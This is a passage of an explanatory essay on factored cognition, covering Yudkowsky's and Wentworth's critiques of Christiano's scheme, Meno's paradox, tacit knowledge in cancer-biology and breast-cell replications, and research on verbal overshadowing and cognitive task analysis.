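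*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, addresses the worry that much of what people know is implicit. It suggests that the scheme could start with a question-answering system that has learned from all of Wikipedia and can combine what it has learned to answer new questions about social life or the physical world. Such a worker would have far more background knowledge than a computer science graduate, but it would have gained that knowledge in training and might be no better than the baker at stating it. So if a tree of such workers matched an expert, that would be weak evidence that the expertise had passed through their messages.

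### Yudkowsky's challenge

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a long critique of Christiano's scheme, and Christiano added replies between the paragraphs. Christiano had earlier asked him to name a problem that such a system could not solve. Yudkowsky imagined workers who know only arithmetic and have one day to work, which is long enough for them to learn algebra. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization.

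This is a way of training neural networks. Training reduces a network's errors by adjusting its parameters a little at a time, rather like walking downhill in fog. The slope tells the walker which way to step, and the curvature tells her how soon the slope will change. For a network with a million parameters, the full table of curvatures, called the Hessian, has a million million entries. Hessian-free methods avoid writing out the table. One way is to compare the slope at two nearby points:

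Hv ≈ (g(θ + εv) − g(θ)) / ε

where θ is the current set of parameters, g is the slope, v is the direction of interest, ε is a small number and Hv is the curvature information along v.

The formula would fit easily into a message, and a worker who received it with the slopes could do the subtraction. Yudkowsky asked how anyone in the tree would come to think of it. He thought people can grasp some of calculus through metaphors, such as acceleration, but no obvious metaphor would let someone without calculus use this method in an engineering design. He also thought such a person would be very unlikely to invent one. He could see the tree succeeding only if the workers ran a program they did not understand, like an immortal dog trained to operate a computer.

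Yudkowsky therefore accepted that a tree can run any procedure, but he denied that the workers' ordinary competence would solve the problem. He called the arrangement a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but follows rules for producing Chinese replies. Yudkowsky thought the whole room might understand Chinese, but the man inside could not use it to order the food he likes. In the same way, workers who don't understand a method can't tell whether somebody is using it for harm, so their good intentions would not make the tree safe.

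Christiano replied that he was not assuming good parts always make a good whole. He hoped to combine weak systems in ways that made them more capable without introducing harmful goals. He proposed running experiments, but not the mathematical one, because inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. He thought a tree could do things that seemed to him even harder, but he was unsure what Yudkowsky would count as harder. He thought they disagreed about how far people can split up thinking, and he hoped to find simple tasks on which they expected different results.

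Yudkowsky also questioned whether more rounds of training would keep helping. AlphaGo, the program that learned to beat the best human Go players, improved by searching ahead, learning to predict the results, and searching again from that better starting point. The rules of Go kept it on course because they determine who has won. He contrasted this with a program that improves its move only by thinking longer, until it settles on one. A copy trained to choose that move immediately still can't improve on it. Likewise, a tree of people without an outside check can do no better than the answers they would eventually settle on.

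Christiano agreed that the scheme can't beat letting a person think for as long as she likes. He expected that even people with only a short time each would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions we face. Neither man had much evidence, and their disagreement was largely about what each could imagine the workers doing.

Yudkowsky's later comment on the FAQ is closer to Polanyi's view. He thought that human intelligence depends on thinking below the level of words, and that what people write or say leaves out much of what makes that thinking work. Someone who can discuss Go but can't improve by playing it for a reasonable amount of time is missing part of ordinary intelligence. A tree would therefore need a step such as "develop a feel for Go by playing", and nobody could check that step by reading it.

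The workers could get around this by doing the arithmetic of a neural network while it learns from thousands of games, but they would then be following steps they didn't understand. That is a serious problem for Christiano, who wanted people to be able to approve each step. It matters less to someone who only wants the tree to play as well as an expert.

### Habits that wait for a cue

A programmer may work by the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and on a Mac. The rule isn't quite true, but it works for her because she remembers other things she knows when they matter. When she sees a file path, she remembers how to write one that works on both systems, and when she sees code for buttons and menus, she remembers a different problem.

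Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, thinks that most understanding consists of a vast number of small habits, each of which does nothing until it meets its cue. He compared a habit to a worker who sits quietly through a meeting until a colleague suggests an idea, then speaks up because she tried it last week without success. In factored cognition, he wrote, the worker presents a report and leaves the meeting before her knowledge becomes relevant.

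This objection would apply even if someone could list every exception to a rule, which the Dreyfuses deny. Suppose that for every exception there is a worker who knows it. The one who knows about file paths may receive a question about sorting names and never see a path. Byrnes could accept that the tree as a whole has the same evidence as an expert, but he doubts that each piece will reach somebody who would see why it matters.

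An advocate could suggest asking a thousand people whether they notice anything wrong with each piece of work. This should catch problems that show up within one piece, but it would do less about a problem that appears only when someone sees two pieces together, such as a file path in one and a plan to sell to Mac users in another. Workers could compare pieces two at a time, but a thousand pieces make about half a million pairs. Finding problems that appear only when someone sees three pieces together would mean checking about 166 million combinations. The argument would then depend mostly on the premise about cost, because the trained model would need to get the benefit of all those comparisons without making them.

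Byrnes made his objection under a post by Rafael Harth. In *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition*, Harth (2020) described himself as one person, just out of a master's degree, working on a problem that Ought had studied for years. He told Byrnes that he had reached a similar conclusion by a different route. When he watched himself think about a hard problem, he felt that he was waiting for the right explanation to appear and could control only which subquestion he thought about. He still thought the difficulty might have a solution, and Byrnes agreed that it was worth trying.

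Harth also doubted that the workers could find good ways to split a problem. The algebra student got better at this over her weeks with the book, and people also improve the concepts they think with as they learn. A tree of people who each work for fifteen minutes has to make the same improvements, though no one works long enough to get better at splitting problems.

### Whether real problems come apart

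John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, attacked the whole approach in a 2022 post that he called a rant and more one-sided than his considered opinion. He called the unlimited tree an infinite bureaucracy. Most real bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, he wrote, but their organisations are still incompetent because it is hard to coordinate people and divide work so that the parts fit together. He thought anyone who had worked at a company with more than a dozen people would know this, and he pointed to Ought's relay trials, in which strangers took turns on programming puzzles and solved few of them.

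His best examples involve only two people. He expected a business owner who was also an expert in contracts to write a better contract than an owner who knew what she wanted working with a lawyer who knew the law. He had seen the same thing with a product designer who could also write code, and with a customer who understood mortgages. People have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries, and he thought they had found no general solution. These are one man's impressions, but the situation is common enough that readers can compare them with their own experience.

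Byrnes, who had worked on engineering teams, agreed. He said ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but only by constantly explaining things to one another until each understands much of what the others are doing. For example, the best solution to a problem with a laser is sometimes to change the software. He thought a hundred people who each spent a tenth of the time would fail, because none of them would understand enough to notice such a solution.

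The advocates knew that dividing up work can go wrong. In one example from the FAQ, someone wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of assistants decides to aim for more views, and another, which doesn't know what the views are for, does this by counting each view three times.

One reader objected that companies regularly do things no individual could, and that start-ups with more employees tend to sell for more. Wentworth answered that a hundred people working for a month get more done because they have a hundred times as many hours as one person. Factored cognition has a harder requirement, that none of them does a large part of the thinking. He accepted that many problems split well, citing assembly lines. But the method can't solve all of a hard problem if even one part can't be split without somebody missing a crucial consideration. This demanding standard is fair for the claim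 that trees could replace every kind of expert, but trees that fail it might still replace some experts.

Wei Dai, himself sceptical of factored cognition, thought Wentworth had not shown that it would share the failures of human organisations. Economists mostly explain inefficient organisations by assuming that the members want different things, but the workers in Christiano's tree all want to help. Wentworth replied that people can share a goal without knowing how much their choices burden one another. Another reader supported Wentworth with an example from the pandemic. The reader's housemates trusted one another completely but spent hours each week negotiating what each could do. They ended most of this by charging a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid. Dai answered that working out such burdens is slow, but that slow work matters less when labour is free.

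Wentworth also worried about which answers would travel up the tree. A worker near the bottom might ignore her question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to hear some argument. If the argument is persuasive, the next worker may pass it on whether or not it is true. In a large enough tree, the messages that reach the top could be the most persuasive of an enormous number, even if every worker means well. A human expert has some protection against this because her mistakes have consequences, as when a baker's bad theory about dough can make her loaves harder to sell.

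Shah thought a tree of identical models would have advantages over a human organisation. People each have to learn an organisation's procedures, and elaborate ones take a long time to learn. If every worker is a copy of the same model, developers can put a great deal of effort into one very detailed way of working together and then use it everywhere. He also thought an enormous tree might use strategies that no human organisation could. Wentworth rejected the point about size because real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. But he accepted that shared procedures could help, and said that if the advocates were relying on such procedures, they should make testing them on people a high priority.

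## Can people ask about what they cannot yet conceive?

Someone has to think of each subquestion, however well the workers in a tree coordinate. The worker with the algebra exercise could have asked a helper about the smallest step in the subgroup, but she would have needed the idea first. This puzzle is much older than factored cognition and appears in Plato's *Meno*, a dialogue from around 385 BC in which Socrates and Meno, a young visitor to Athens, try to work out what virtue is.

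### Meno's dilemma

When Socrates admits that he doesn't know what virtue is and suggests looking for it together, Meno asks how he can look for something he doesn't know. Meno also asks how Socrates would recognise it if he found it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma (80d–e in the standard numbering):

1. For anything you might inquire into, either you know it or you don't.
2. If you know it, you have no need to inquire.
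3. If you don't know it, you can't inquire, because you don't know what to look for.
4. So inquiry is either unnecessary or impossible.

The argument uses "know it" in two senses. In step 2 it means knowing the answer, and in step 3 it means knowing what the question is about. Someone who asks when the last bus leaves knows what she is looking for without knowing the time, so the dilemma doesn't stop her. The dilemma is more troubling when the asker has almost no idea what she is looking for.

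Socrates' version also leaves out Meno's worry about recognising the answer. A worker in a question tree faces both difficulties, because she has to word a subquestion and then decide whether to trust the answer.

### Doubling the square

Socrates calls over one of Meno's slaves, a boy who has never studied geometry. He draws a square with two-foot sides and an area of four square feet, and asks how long the sides would be if the area were doubled. The boy says four feet. Socrates draws that square, and the boy sees that its area is sixteen. He tries three feet, which gives nine, and then admits that he doesn't know.

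The boy could never have found the right length by guessing numbers, because it is √8 feet, or about 2.83, and no whole number or fraction equals it exactly. Socrates tells him that if he would rather not calculate, he can point to the line. Socrates then puts four of the original squares together and draws a line from corner to corner in each, so that the four lines make a tilted square in the middle. Each line cuts its square in half, so the tilted square contains four halves of two square feet each, or eight square feet in all. The boy points to the line, and Socrates tells him that learned people call it the diagonal.

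Socrates knew the answer before he started, and some of his questions gave it away, although he claims that he taught the boy nothing and only asked questions. For example, he asked whether a line from corner to corner cuts each square in half, and the boy only had to agree. The boy did not think of drawing those lines, which is the step that solves the problem.

The boy did judge the results himself, though, rejecting sixteen and nine and accepting eight by counting. So a beginner can check in a few minutes an answer he could not have put into words. In a tree, somebody who did not already know the answer would still have to do what Socrates did.

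### How philosophers answered Meno

Plato's best-known reply is recollection. Socrates says he has heard from priests and priestesses that the soul is immortal and has already learned everything, so what we call learning is remembering. He later says he wouldn't insist on every part of this story, only that people are better off believing they should inquire. This solution is incomplete because it doesn't explain how the soul first learned things.

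Plato also has a less mystical reply. The boy ends the lesson with true beliefs that are not yet knowledge. Socrates says they are like a dream, and that more questions, asked in different ways, would turn them into knowledge. Later he points out that a man with a true belief about the road to Larissa will get there just as well as a man who knows the way.

In *The Possibility of Inquiry* (2014), Gail Fine, a scholar of ancient philosophy, argues that step 3 is false because a person who lacks knowledge of something can still have true beliefs about it that are good enough to direct a search. On her reading, recollection has a separate role, which is to explain why people tend to keep their true beliefs and give up their false ones when questioned.

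This fits the boy's first attempts. He correctly believed the side had to be longer than two feet and shorter than four. It also suggests that workers in a tree can be wrong about a lot and still ask useful questions. But the boy's true beliefs about the length did not lead him to the diagonal.

In the *Posterior Analytics*, Aristotle replies to the *Meno* that a person can know something in one way and not in another. Someone who knows that the angles of every triangle add up to two right angles already knows this, in a general way, about a triangle she has never seen. When she realises that a figure drawn in a semicircle is a triangle, she learns the fact about that particular one. A tree could do the same, with one worker supplying the rule and another the figure. But Aristotle's example covers only answers that follow from general knowledge somebody already has, and the boy in the *Meno*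 knew no rule about diagonals.

Polanyi thought the *Meno* proved that not all knowledge is explicit. If all knowledge were explicit, he argued in *The Tacit Dimension*, nobody could recognise a problem or look for its solution. He thought scientists sense that scattered clues belong together before they can say how. His example was the followers of Copernicus, who insisted for 140 years, until Newton proved it, that the Earth really goes round the Sun.

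The algebra student's suspicion about the smallest step is a modest example of what Polanyi meant. People can state a hunch like hers in a message even when they can't explain the reasons for it, but the hunch forms in someone who has all the clues in mind at once. Hunches can also be wrong, as when some nineteenth-century astronomers were sure of a planet that did not exist.

### Questions with answers nobody can formulate

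The astronomers' mistake began with a good question. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's closest point to the Sun was moving round slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. He had earlier used disturbances in the orbit of Uranus to calculate the position of an unseen planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune very near that position. So he proposed that something was disturbing Mercury too, and astronomers spent decades looking for a planet they called Vulcan.

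The right answer came in 1915 with Einstein's general theory of relativity. On this theory, the closest point moves forward on each orbit by an extra angle of

Δφ = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the Sun, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the orbit's long axis and e measures how far the orbit is from a circle. For Mercury this is about five ten-millionths of a radian. Mercury goes round the Sun about 415 times a century, so the shift adds up to 43 arcseconds, which matches the discrepancy.

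The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger wrote about people in the position of those astronomers, and collected the essays in *On What We Know We Don't Know* (1992). He distinguished two predicaments. In a p-predicament, a person thinks a question has a right answer, but she sees a decisive objection to every answer she can think of. In a b-predicament, the question has a right answer that she cannot conceive of.

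One of Bromberger's examples was why a kettle hums just before the water boils. Someone may be sure there is a reason and be able to rule out a rattling lid, yet never think of steam bubbles that rise from the hot bottom and collapse in the cooler water above. The believers in Vulcan were in a b-predicament but not a p-predicament, since they thought they had a good answer.

For Bromberger, explaining something to a person means getting her out of one of these predicaments. An answerer may therefore have to give her what she needs to understand the answer, as well as the answer itself.

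### What the asker can describe

Someone who has the right concepts and lacks only the answer can ask an exact question, such as "What is 300 × 5019?" A tree can answer such a question whenever some worker knows the answer or can work it out.

Another asker can describe the answer only by its role, such as whatever makes the kettle hum or whatever shifts Mercury's orbit. A tree can help her if one of its workers has the missing concept and can explain it in terms she already understands. Explaining "diagonal" takes one sentence, but a physics student needs years to learn curved spacetime, though a worker with the formula and a table of values could confirm that the formula gives 43 arcseconds without understanding why. If nobody in the tree has the concept, the workers have to invent it knowing only what it must achieve, and Yudkowsky expected them to fail at this.

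Asking is hardest when the asker can't describe what she needs to know well enough to identify it. The physicists who ran a long lead to the top of their laser, for example, had no reason to ask about leads. An asker can always write "What else should I know?", but that question is so broad that the answerer has to guess what she is missing, and he can't mention a habit he has never noticed in himself.

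The asker can improve her chances by stating her purpose. If a physicist asks how to wire a capacitor, she will probably get a circuit diagram. If she says it is for the top electrode of a gas laser and attaches a sketch, someone who has built such a laser may see that the lead is too long. In Ought's examples, the helper isn't told the purpose, and someone who sees only "300 × 5019" can't notice that it is the wrong calculation.

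### The cancer biology replications

From 2013 to 2020, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to repeat experiments from important papers published between 2010 and 2012. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team chose 193 experiments from 53 papers and could not design a complete protocol for any of them from the paper alone, so they wrote to the original researchers for the missing details. They needed only a few clarifications for 17 experiments, and strong or extreme ones for 39.

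Many of the gaps were details that a trained biologist knows to ask about, such as the number of cells to inject into each mouse, how long to wait before measuring, and the catalogue numbers of the materials. Errington and colleagues already had the concepts they needed to ask about these details, so their questions should have been easy for the people who had done the work.

The answers were often poor anyway. The project rated the original researchers very or extremely helpful for 79 experiments, and for 61 they were no help at all or did not reply. One answered a request for details with "a standard procedure was used." Long lists of questions were not the main reason, since the correlation between clarification needed and help given was only −0.20. Much of this failure therefore came from unwillingness to help. It tells us little about the limits of writing, because a tree's workers are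 supposed to want to help.

Good answers could fill many of the gaps. *Establishing Institutional Scores With the Rigor and Transparency Index* describes a comparison that scored papers on how fully they report their methods. The original papers averaged 3.40, and the project's own reports, written after its team questioned the original researchers, averaged 7.61.

The next stage gives better evidence about questions nobody thought to ask. Other scientists, often including someone from the original team, reviewed the detailed protocols, and the project published protocols for 87 experiments. It started 76 of them, and only 25 ran as written. The other 51 needed changes, and the project could make all the necessary changes for 21 of them.

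In one case, the researchers injected mice with cancer cells engineered to glow. The cells had glowed strongly beforehand, but the tumours stayed dark as the disease progressed. The team got round this by selecting the brightest cells and running a pilot study to find a better schedule, so it did not need to learn what the original laboratory had done differently. In another case, a brain tumour experiment required at least 80 per cent of the cells to take up a gene. The team tried new cells and the original authors' suggestions, but never reached 80 per cent and gave up.

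Some of the 51 experiments that needed changes needed only routine ones, such as adjusting the concentration of an antibody, and not a detail that no one had thought to mention. Errington and colleagues also point out that an original result may have been wrong, in which case no question would have recovered a missing step. They could not tell these explanations apart.

Even very helpful authors could not remove the doubt. For an experiment on how a protein in the tissue around a tumour affects the tumour's spread, the original authors supplied the mouse strain, raw data, tumour cells and a detailed microscopy protocol. The *Replication Study* still warns of features "that could be critical, but unidentified", and lists possibilities such as the bacteria living in the mice, the room temperature and the type of bedding.

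Asking experts which differences matter may not help much either. In the replication of a study of Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, reviewers raised no concern when the project proposed using different cell lines from the original. After the replication failed to find a significant effect, reviewers pointed to the cell lines as a likely reason. They may have been right, or they may have been trying to defend the original finding.

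Unmentioned habits can have a large effect on the results of stem-cell research. *Application of human induced pluripotent stem cells for tissue modeling and therapy* reports that when several laboratories grew nerve cells from the same stem-cell lines with the same protocols, the team doing the work accounted for up to 60 per cent of the variation in the results. The differences came from things like whether anyone fed the cells at weekends, which papers often leave out. Researchers could still recover the biological effects by adjusting statistically for the laboratory, without having to identify every habit.

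### Two laboratories and one sample of tissue

Mina Bissell's laboratory in Berkeley and Kornelia Polyak's in Boston were collaborating on human breast cells, but their profiles of what was in the tissue did not match. Both used fluorescence-activated cell sorting, in which researchers break tissue into single cells and add antibodies that carry coloured dyes and stick to particular proteins on the cell surface. A machine then sorts the cells by colour.

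William Hines and colleagues (2014) described the search for the cause in *Sorting Out the FACS*. Gordon Lithgow, Monica Driscoll and Patrick Phillips later wrote in *Nature* that the search took more than a year. The laboratories found the cause by doing the experiment side by side. According to PBS's *Why Should Scientific Results Be Reproducible?*, one had been stirring its samples vigorously and the other had been rocking them gently. Once they knew this, their profiles agreed.

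How tissue is handled could matter. *Of Mice and Women*, a review of breast stem-cell research, explains that enzymes may have to work on the tissue for 8 to 15 hours and can cut off the surface proteins that the antibodies are meant to bind. *Murine mammary stem/progenitor cell isolation* describes how another group separated mouse breast cells in several ways. The group got reliable results from a slow overnight method but released very few cells of one type with published fast methods. It concludes only that the fast methods are hard to use without every detail from the people who published them, not that they are bad.

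The two laboratories had the concepts they needed, since everyone involved knew what stirring and rocking were. They could also describe the answer as whatever made their profiles differ. The question was clear and went to the people best qualified to answer it, but none of them knew the answer. Neither laboratory could see that its own way of mixing was unusual until somebody watched the other one at work.

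Written instructions could also have conveyed the answer. Polyak Lab's *Purification of cells from primary human breast tissue*, an undated protocol, calls for digesting the tissue for two to eight hours in a bottle with a stir bar. But a reader who rocked her samples might still have passed over the stir bar as a minor detail.

The laboratories could have used a tree to find the difference by comparison. Suppose workers had listed sixteen differences between the two procedures, only one of which mattered. The laboratories could have swapped half of them, checked whether the results changed, and kept halving the remaining candidates, finding the cause in four rounds. But someone would have had to list the method of mixing, which could have been missed because "digest with agitation" accurately describes both procedures. Someone watching the work would see the stir bar even if nobody had thought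 to mention it.

Exchanging materials has the same advantage. *The risks of the replication drive* (Bissell, 2013) describes colleagues at Genentech who had worked in Bissell's laboratory and knew its methods well, but could not get the same cell colonies. The two groups swapped cells and gels and found that the trouble lay in cells from an outside cell bank, without anyone having to guess beforehand what was wrong with them. Bissell advises people who fail to repeat a result to visit the original laboratory if emails and phone calls don't solve the problem. She was defending laboratories like her own against outside checks, but her own students and postdocs sometimes need months or a year to repeat the laboratory's experiments, even with the original authors' help.

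Sometimes there is no disagreement to prompt the question. Thi, Del Toro and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive identification, isolation, and culture of human breast cell types*, a later study that Hines led, sorted breast cells using a standard marker for the cells that line blood vessels. When they measured more than 100 gene transcripts in what they took to be a different cell type, they found high levels of one that did not belong there. The marker had missed some of the blood-vessel cells, which ended up in the wrong group. Before this measurement, they had no reason to ask about contamination. A tree could copy this by routinely running broad checks and passing anything odd to a new worker, who would then have something definite to ask about.

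### An experiment that would settle it

The laboratory cases can't show how much expertise written questions could have passed on, because nobody held the other causes of failure fixed. A better test would use perhaps twenty methods that the original laboratories can demonstrate on demand, so that a false original result couldn't explain a failure. Some new teams would get the protocol and could send as many written questions as they liked. Others would also get video, and others would visit the original laboratories. A final group would send written questions through a tree of workers, with a fresh worker every fifteen minutes.

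When a team failed, the organisers would find the missing detail and search the messages for it. If the original laboratory could state the detail in a sentence but nobody had asked, the difficulty would be in thinking of the question, and better checklists or routine comparisons might help. If visitors succeeded and no one could say what they had picked up, they would have learned something that neither laboratory could ask about or describe. An easier first step would be to look at the 51 cancer experiments that needed changes and count how many of the changes concerned something the replicators had already asked about.

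## Does putting a skill into words distort it?

Even when an expert is asked a good question and wants to answer it, describing the clues she relies on might leave her with a wrong account of what she does, or make her own judgement worse for a while. Polanyi thought that attending to the clues behind a skill disrupts it, and an expert can't describe her clues without attending to them.

Verbal overshadowing is a drop in performance after a person describes in words what they perceived or did. Psychologists have studied it since 1990, mostly with faces.

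### Describing a bank robber

*Verbal overshadowing of visual memories* (Schooler and Engstler-Schooler, 1990) reports the experiment that started this research. People watched a video of a staged bank robbery. Half of them then described the robber in writing, while the others listed American states and their capitals. When everyone tried to pick him out from a set of photographs, those who had described him were 25 percentage points less likely to succeed. This was surprising because going over something in your mind usually helps you remember it.

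Later experiments often found a smaller drop. When Meissner and Brigham combined them in 2001, the average was about 12 points. Even that may be too high, because the studies were small. More of them found significant results than their size would predict, which suggests that some null results went unpublished.

In *Registered Replication Report* (2014), Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories, using the original video and a procedure they had agreed with Schooler. Participants watched the 44-second robbery, then spent five minutes either describing the robber's face in as much detail as possible or listing countries and capitals. After twenty minutes on a crossword, they looked at eight photographs and either chose one or said the robber wasn't there. The describers were only 4 percentage points less likely to choose him, and no single laboratory's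 result was clearly different from zero.

One of the laboratories then noticed that the study had its tasks in the wrong order. In the 1990 experiment with the 25-point drop, the crossword or similar task came before the description, not after it. The organisers decided to repeat the study in the right order before anyone had analysed the first results, and 22 laboratories took part. This time the describers were 16 points less likely to choose the robber, and all 22 laboratories found a drop.

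These two figures help explain why earlier studies disagreed. If about half the comparison group recognises the robber, a researcher needs roughly 150 people per group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 16-point drop, and about 2,500 per group to have the same chance of detecting a 4-point drop.

It is less clear why the order matters so much, because moving the crossword changes two gaps at once. In the second study, people waited twenty minutes before describing the robber, so their memory may already have begun to fade. They also went straight from the description to the photographs, so any effect of describing the robber had no time to wear off. Alogna and colleagues point out that the difference matters to the police. Witnesses rarely describe a criminal right after the crime, but they also rarely see a line-up right after describing him. If only the second gap matters, an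 expert in a question tree could avoid the harm by taking a break.

The replications measured the effect precisely for one man's face, but they don't show that it would be as large for other faces or for dough.

### What describing might do to a memory

Psychologists have proposed three main explanations, which make different predictions.

One explanation is that the witness creates a faulty verbal record. She writes "thin nose, brown hair", and when she looks at the photographs she compares them with those words as well as with her visual memory. On this account, a witness who writes a worse description should make more mistakes, and describing one man should not make her worse at recognising another. The original memory seems to survive. Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino cite an experiment from the 1990 paper in which giving people less time to choose reduced the harm. The reasoning was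 that people recall the accurate visual memory before the verbal one, so hurrying them keeps the words from affecting their choice.

Another explanation is that describing a face changes how the witness looks at faces. People usually recognise a face as a whole but have to describe it one feature at a time, so she may still be thinking about noses and chins when she sees the photographs. This could happen even if her description was accurate. If this explanation is right, describing any face should make her worse at recognising all faces for a while, until she goes back to looking at them in her usual way.

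She may also become more cautious. After struggling to describe the robber, she may decide that she doesn't remember him well enough to accuse anyone. In that case her memory is as good as before, and the drop should disappear if she has to choose a photograph.

The replications give some support to the idea that describing the robber made people more cautious. Among people who answered wrongly, describers were less likely to pick an innocent man and more likely to say the robber wasn't there. The difference was about 12 percentage points in the first study and 15 in the second, though the 1990 paper had found none. But the robber was in every set of photographs, so saying he was absent was always a mistake. Including sets without him would have shown whether describers were usefully careful or had lost part of their memory of him.

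The explanations can all be partly true. *When do words hurt?* argues for several processes and reports that the demands of the final memory test can weaken the effect or even reverse it. So the size of the effect when people try to pick a robber out of photographs is a poor guide to how much putting a skill into words would affect a baker.

### Wine and golf

Melcher and Schooler (1996), in *The Misremembrance of Wines Past*, tested the idea that describing something does harm when a person can perceive it better than she can describe it, as most of us can with faces. They compared non-drinkers, untrained wine drinkers, and trained experts. Describing a wine they had tasted made the untrained drinkers worse at recognising it later. It had no significant effect on the non-drinkers, who had little ability of either kind, or on the experts, who had plenty of both. In a later experiment with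 mushrooms, describing harmed only the people who had just learned to tell them apart by eye.

If this idea is right, a self-taught baker with decades of practice is at more risk than someone who teaches baking. The evidence is fairly thin, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. It is also unclear how vocabulary would protect an expert. *Language does not explain the wine-specific memory advantage of wine experts* compared 24 experts with 24 novices. The experts remembered wines better and described smells more accurately, but people who were better at naming smells were not better at remembering them. Memory for wine seems to come from tasting a lot of it rather than from having words for it.

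*Dissociating Positive and Negative Influences of Verbal Processing* (2012) found that describing faces and objects interfered with recognising unfamiliar ones but not familiar ones. This is encouraging for experts, who mostly judge kinds of things they know well. But the details of each case are usually new, and it's hard to say whether knowing the kind is enough to prevent the interference.

Describing a physical skill may impair it too. The University of Michigan's *Overthinking and motor skills* reports an experiment in which Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson asked 80 golfers to learn an unusual putt. The golfers practised until they holed three putts in a row, spent five minutes either describing what they had done or doing an unrelated verbal task, and then tried to hole three in a row again. Among the more skilled golfers, those who had described the putt needed twice as many attempts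 as those who hadn't. Describing the putt made no significant difference to the less skilled golfers.

Even the better golfers were amateurs, who took about 42 shots to play nine holes. According to the University of St Andrews' *Putting off the perfect putt?*, Anderson thought that professionals who had practised talking about their skill might be less affected. This fits the wine results, but he had not tested it, and he and Flegal had not measured whether the harm lasted.

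Flegal and Anderson suggested that the better golfers suffered more because their skill depended less on knowledge they could put into words. A later experiment in Paris did not support this. Eighty people who had never played golf learned to putt. Half started close to the hole and moved back, so they made few mistakes and had little reason to think about technique. The others started far away and moved closer, missing about half their putts and trying out theories about what was going wrong. Half of each group then wrote about the experience for three minutes, and everyone took 40 putts from a new distance.

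The only clear harm was among the people with theories. Those who had written nothing improved from about 25 successful putts in 40 to about 30, while those who had written improved only from 26 to 29. If describing mainly harms unstated skill, the people who had made few mistakes should have suffered most. But the difference between the two ways of learning was not significant in a direct comparison, so it is weak evidence. The experiment still counts against the belief that beginners benefit from putting their movements into words.

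In *The effects of conscious processing on golf putting proficiency and kinematics*, Toner and Moran had expert golfers consciously adjust their putting technique. The timing of their strokes changed, but they holed as many putts as before. This suggests that Polanyi was right that attention alters a skilled movement, but that the change may not affect the result.

### Thinking aloud and explaining

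In the studies of faces and golf, people had to give descriptions they wouldn't otherwise have given. People who think aloud instead say whatever is already going through their minds as they work, without trying to explain it. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that this should not change how well people do, because it adds no new thinking.

In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best tested whether speaking during a task changes how well people do it. They combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke with people who worked in silence. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which was indistinguishable from zero even after they allowed for whether the task was mainly visual. People told to describe or explain, rather than just think aloud, did better than the silent group. Both kinds of speaking tended to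 slow people down.

Explaining usually helps, at least on the tasks in these studies, and verbal overshadowing is an exception. The comparison is not quite direct, because people in the meta-analysis spoke during the task, while the witnesses and golfers wrote about it afterwards and then tried again. The meta-analysis result is also an average, and other researchers have found that thinking aloud can hinder people when they recognise faces or solve puzzles that depend on sudden insight.

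The meta-analysis supports using think-aloud transcripts, such as those of chess players choosing a move, as evidence about experts. *Cognitive Mediation of Putting* used the same method with golfers. Both the more skilled and the less skilled golfers reported more thoughts during harder putts, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they mentioned stroke mechanics. The study concluded that skilled golfers have more refined ways of planning and analysing, which is hard to reconcile with the Dreyfuses' picture of an expert who simply responds.

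But a transcript can be harmless to the speaker and still leave out most of what she relies on. The clues Polanyi had in mind never become thoughts she could report.

### What experts leave out

Omission is a separate problem from distortion. An expert who omits a step keeps her skill and tells the truth, but a reader who follows her account will fail. Richard Clark, an educational psychologist who studied how surgeons and other specialists describe their work, thought that experts describing a procedure unaided leave out as much as 70 per cent of what a learner needs. They tend to leave out more about how they decide than about what they do with their hands.

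A percentage like this needs a complete list to measure against, and researchers usually make one by combining what several experts said. Anything they all leave out goes uncounted, so the true figure could be higher. It could also be lower, if one surgeon omits a step because she can operate well without it.

Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview methods for recovering what an unaided description misses. The details vary, but a typical version goes like this:

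1. The interviewer learns the vocabulary of the work and, if possible, watches it.
2. She takes each expert separately through particular cases, asking at each point what the expert noticed, what else he considered, and what would have changed his mind.
3. She combines the accounts and takes them back to the experts to correct.
4. Someone less experienced tries to follow the result, and the interviewer asks the experts about any point where that person gets stuck.

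Asking about particular cases helps because experts can often remember an event better than they can state a rule. A baker who answers "How can you tell?" with the floured-finger test may not think of the cold kitchen, but if the interviewer asks about the last batch that went wrong, she may remember that it was January. Feigenbaum's experts remembered exceptions to his rules in the same way.

Colby Tofel-Grehl and David Feldon combined studies of training based on these interviews and found a large average advantage over other training. This is more useful evidence than a count of steps because it shows that learners gained something. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from the recovered steps, since a course built from careful interviews is likely to be better organised in other ways too.

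The method has limits. People who anticipated an electric shock but named the wrong syllables would give an interviewer the wrong syllables every time. Researchers who study transcripts of people's thoughts usually consider an invented report worse than a missing one, because they will analyse the invented one as if it were true. When experts can't report their clues, it may be better to watch what they do and infer guidance from that, as some organisations do.

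Cognitive task analysis doesn't fit easily into Ought's tree either. A good interviewer notices something odd in an answer and asks the same person about it, whereas in Ought's scheme a follow-up goes to a stranger. But many of the interviewer's questions are standard ones that would fit in a message, such as "What would a beginner get wrong here?" or "When did this last fail?" A worker who knows little about baking could send such questions to an expert and pass the answers to a novice working with dough.

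### Language models that reason in writing

Researchers can compare a language model's immediate answers with the answers it gives after writing out its reasoning, which is called chain of thought. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested whether written reasoning made models worse at six kinds of task on which deliberation makes people worse.

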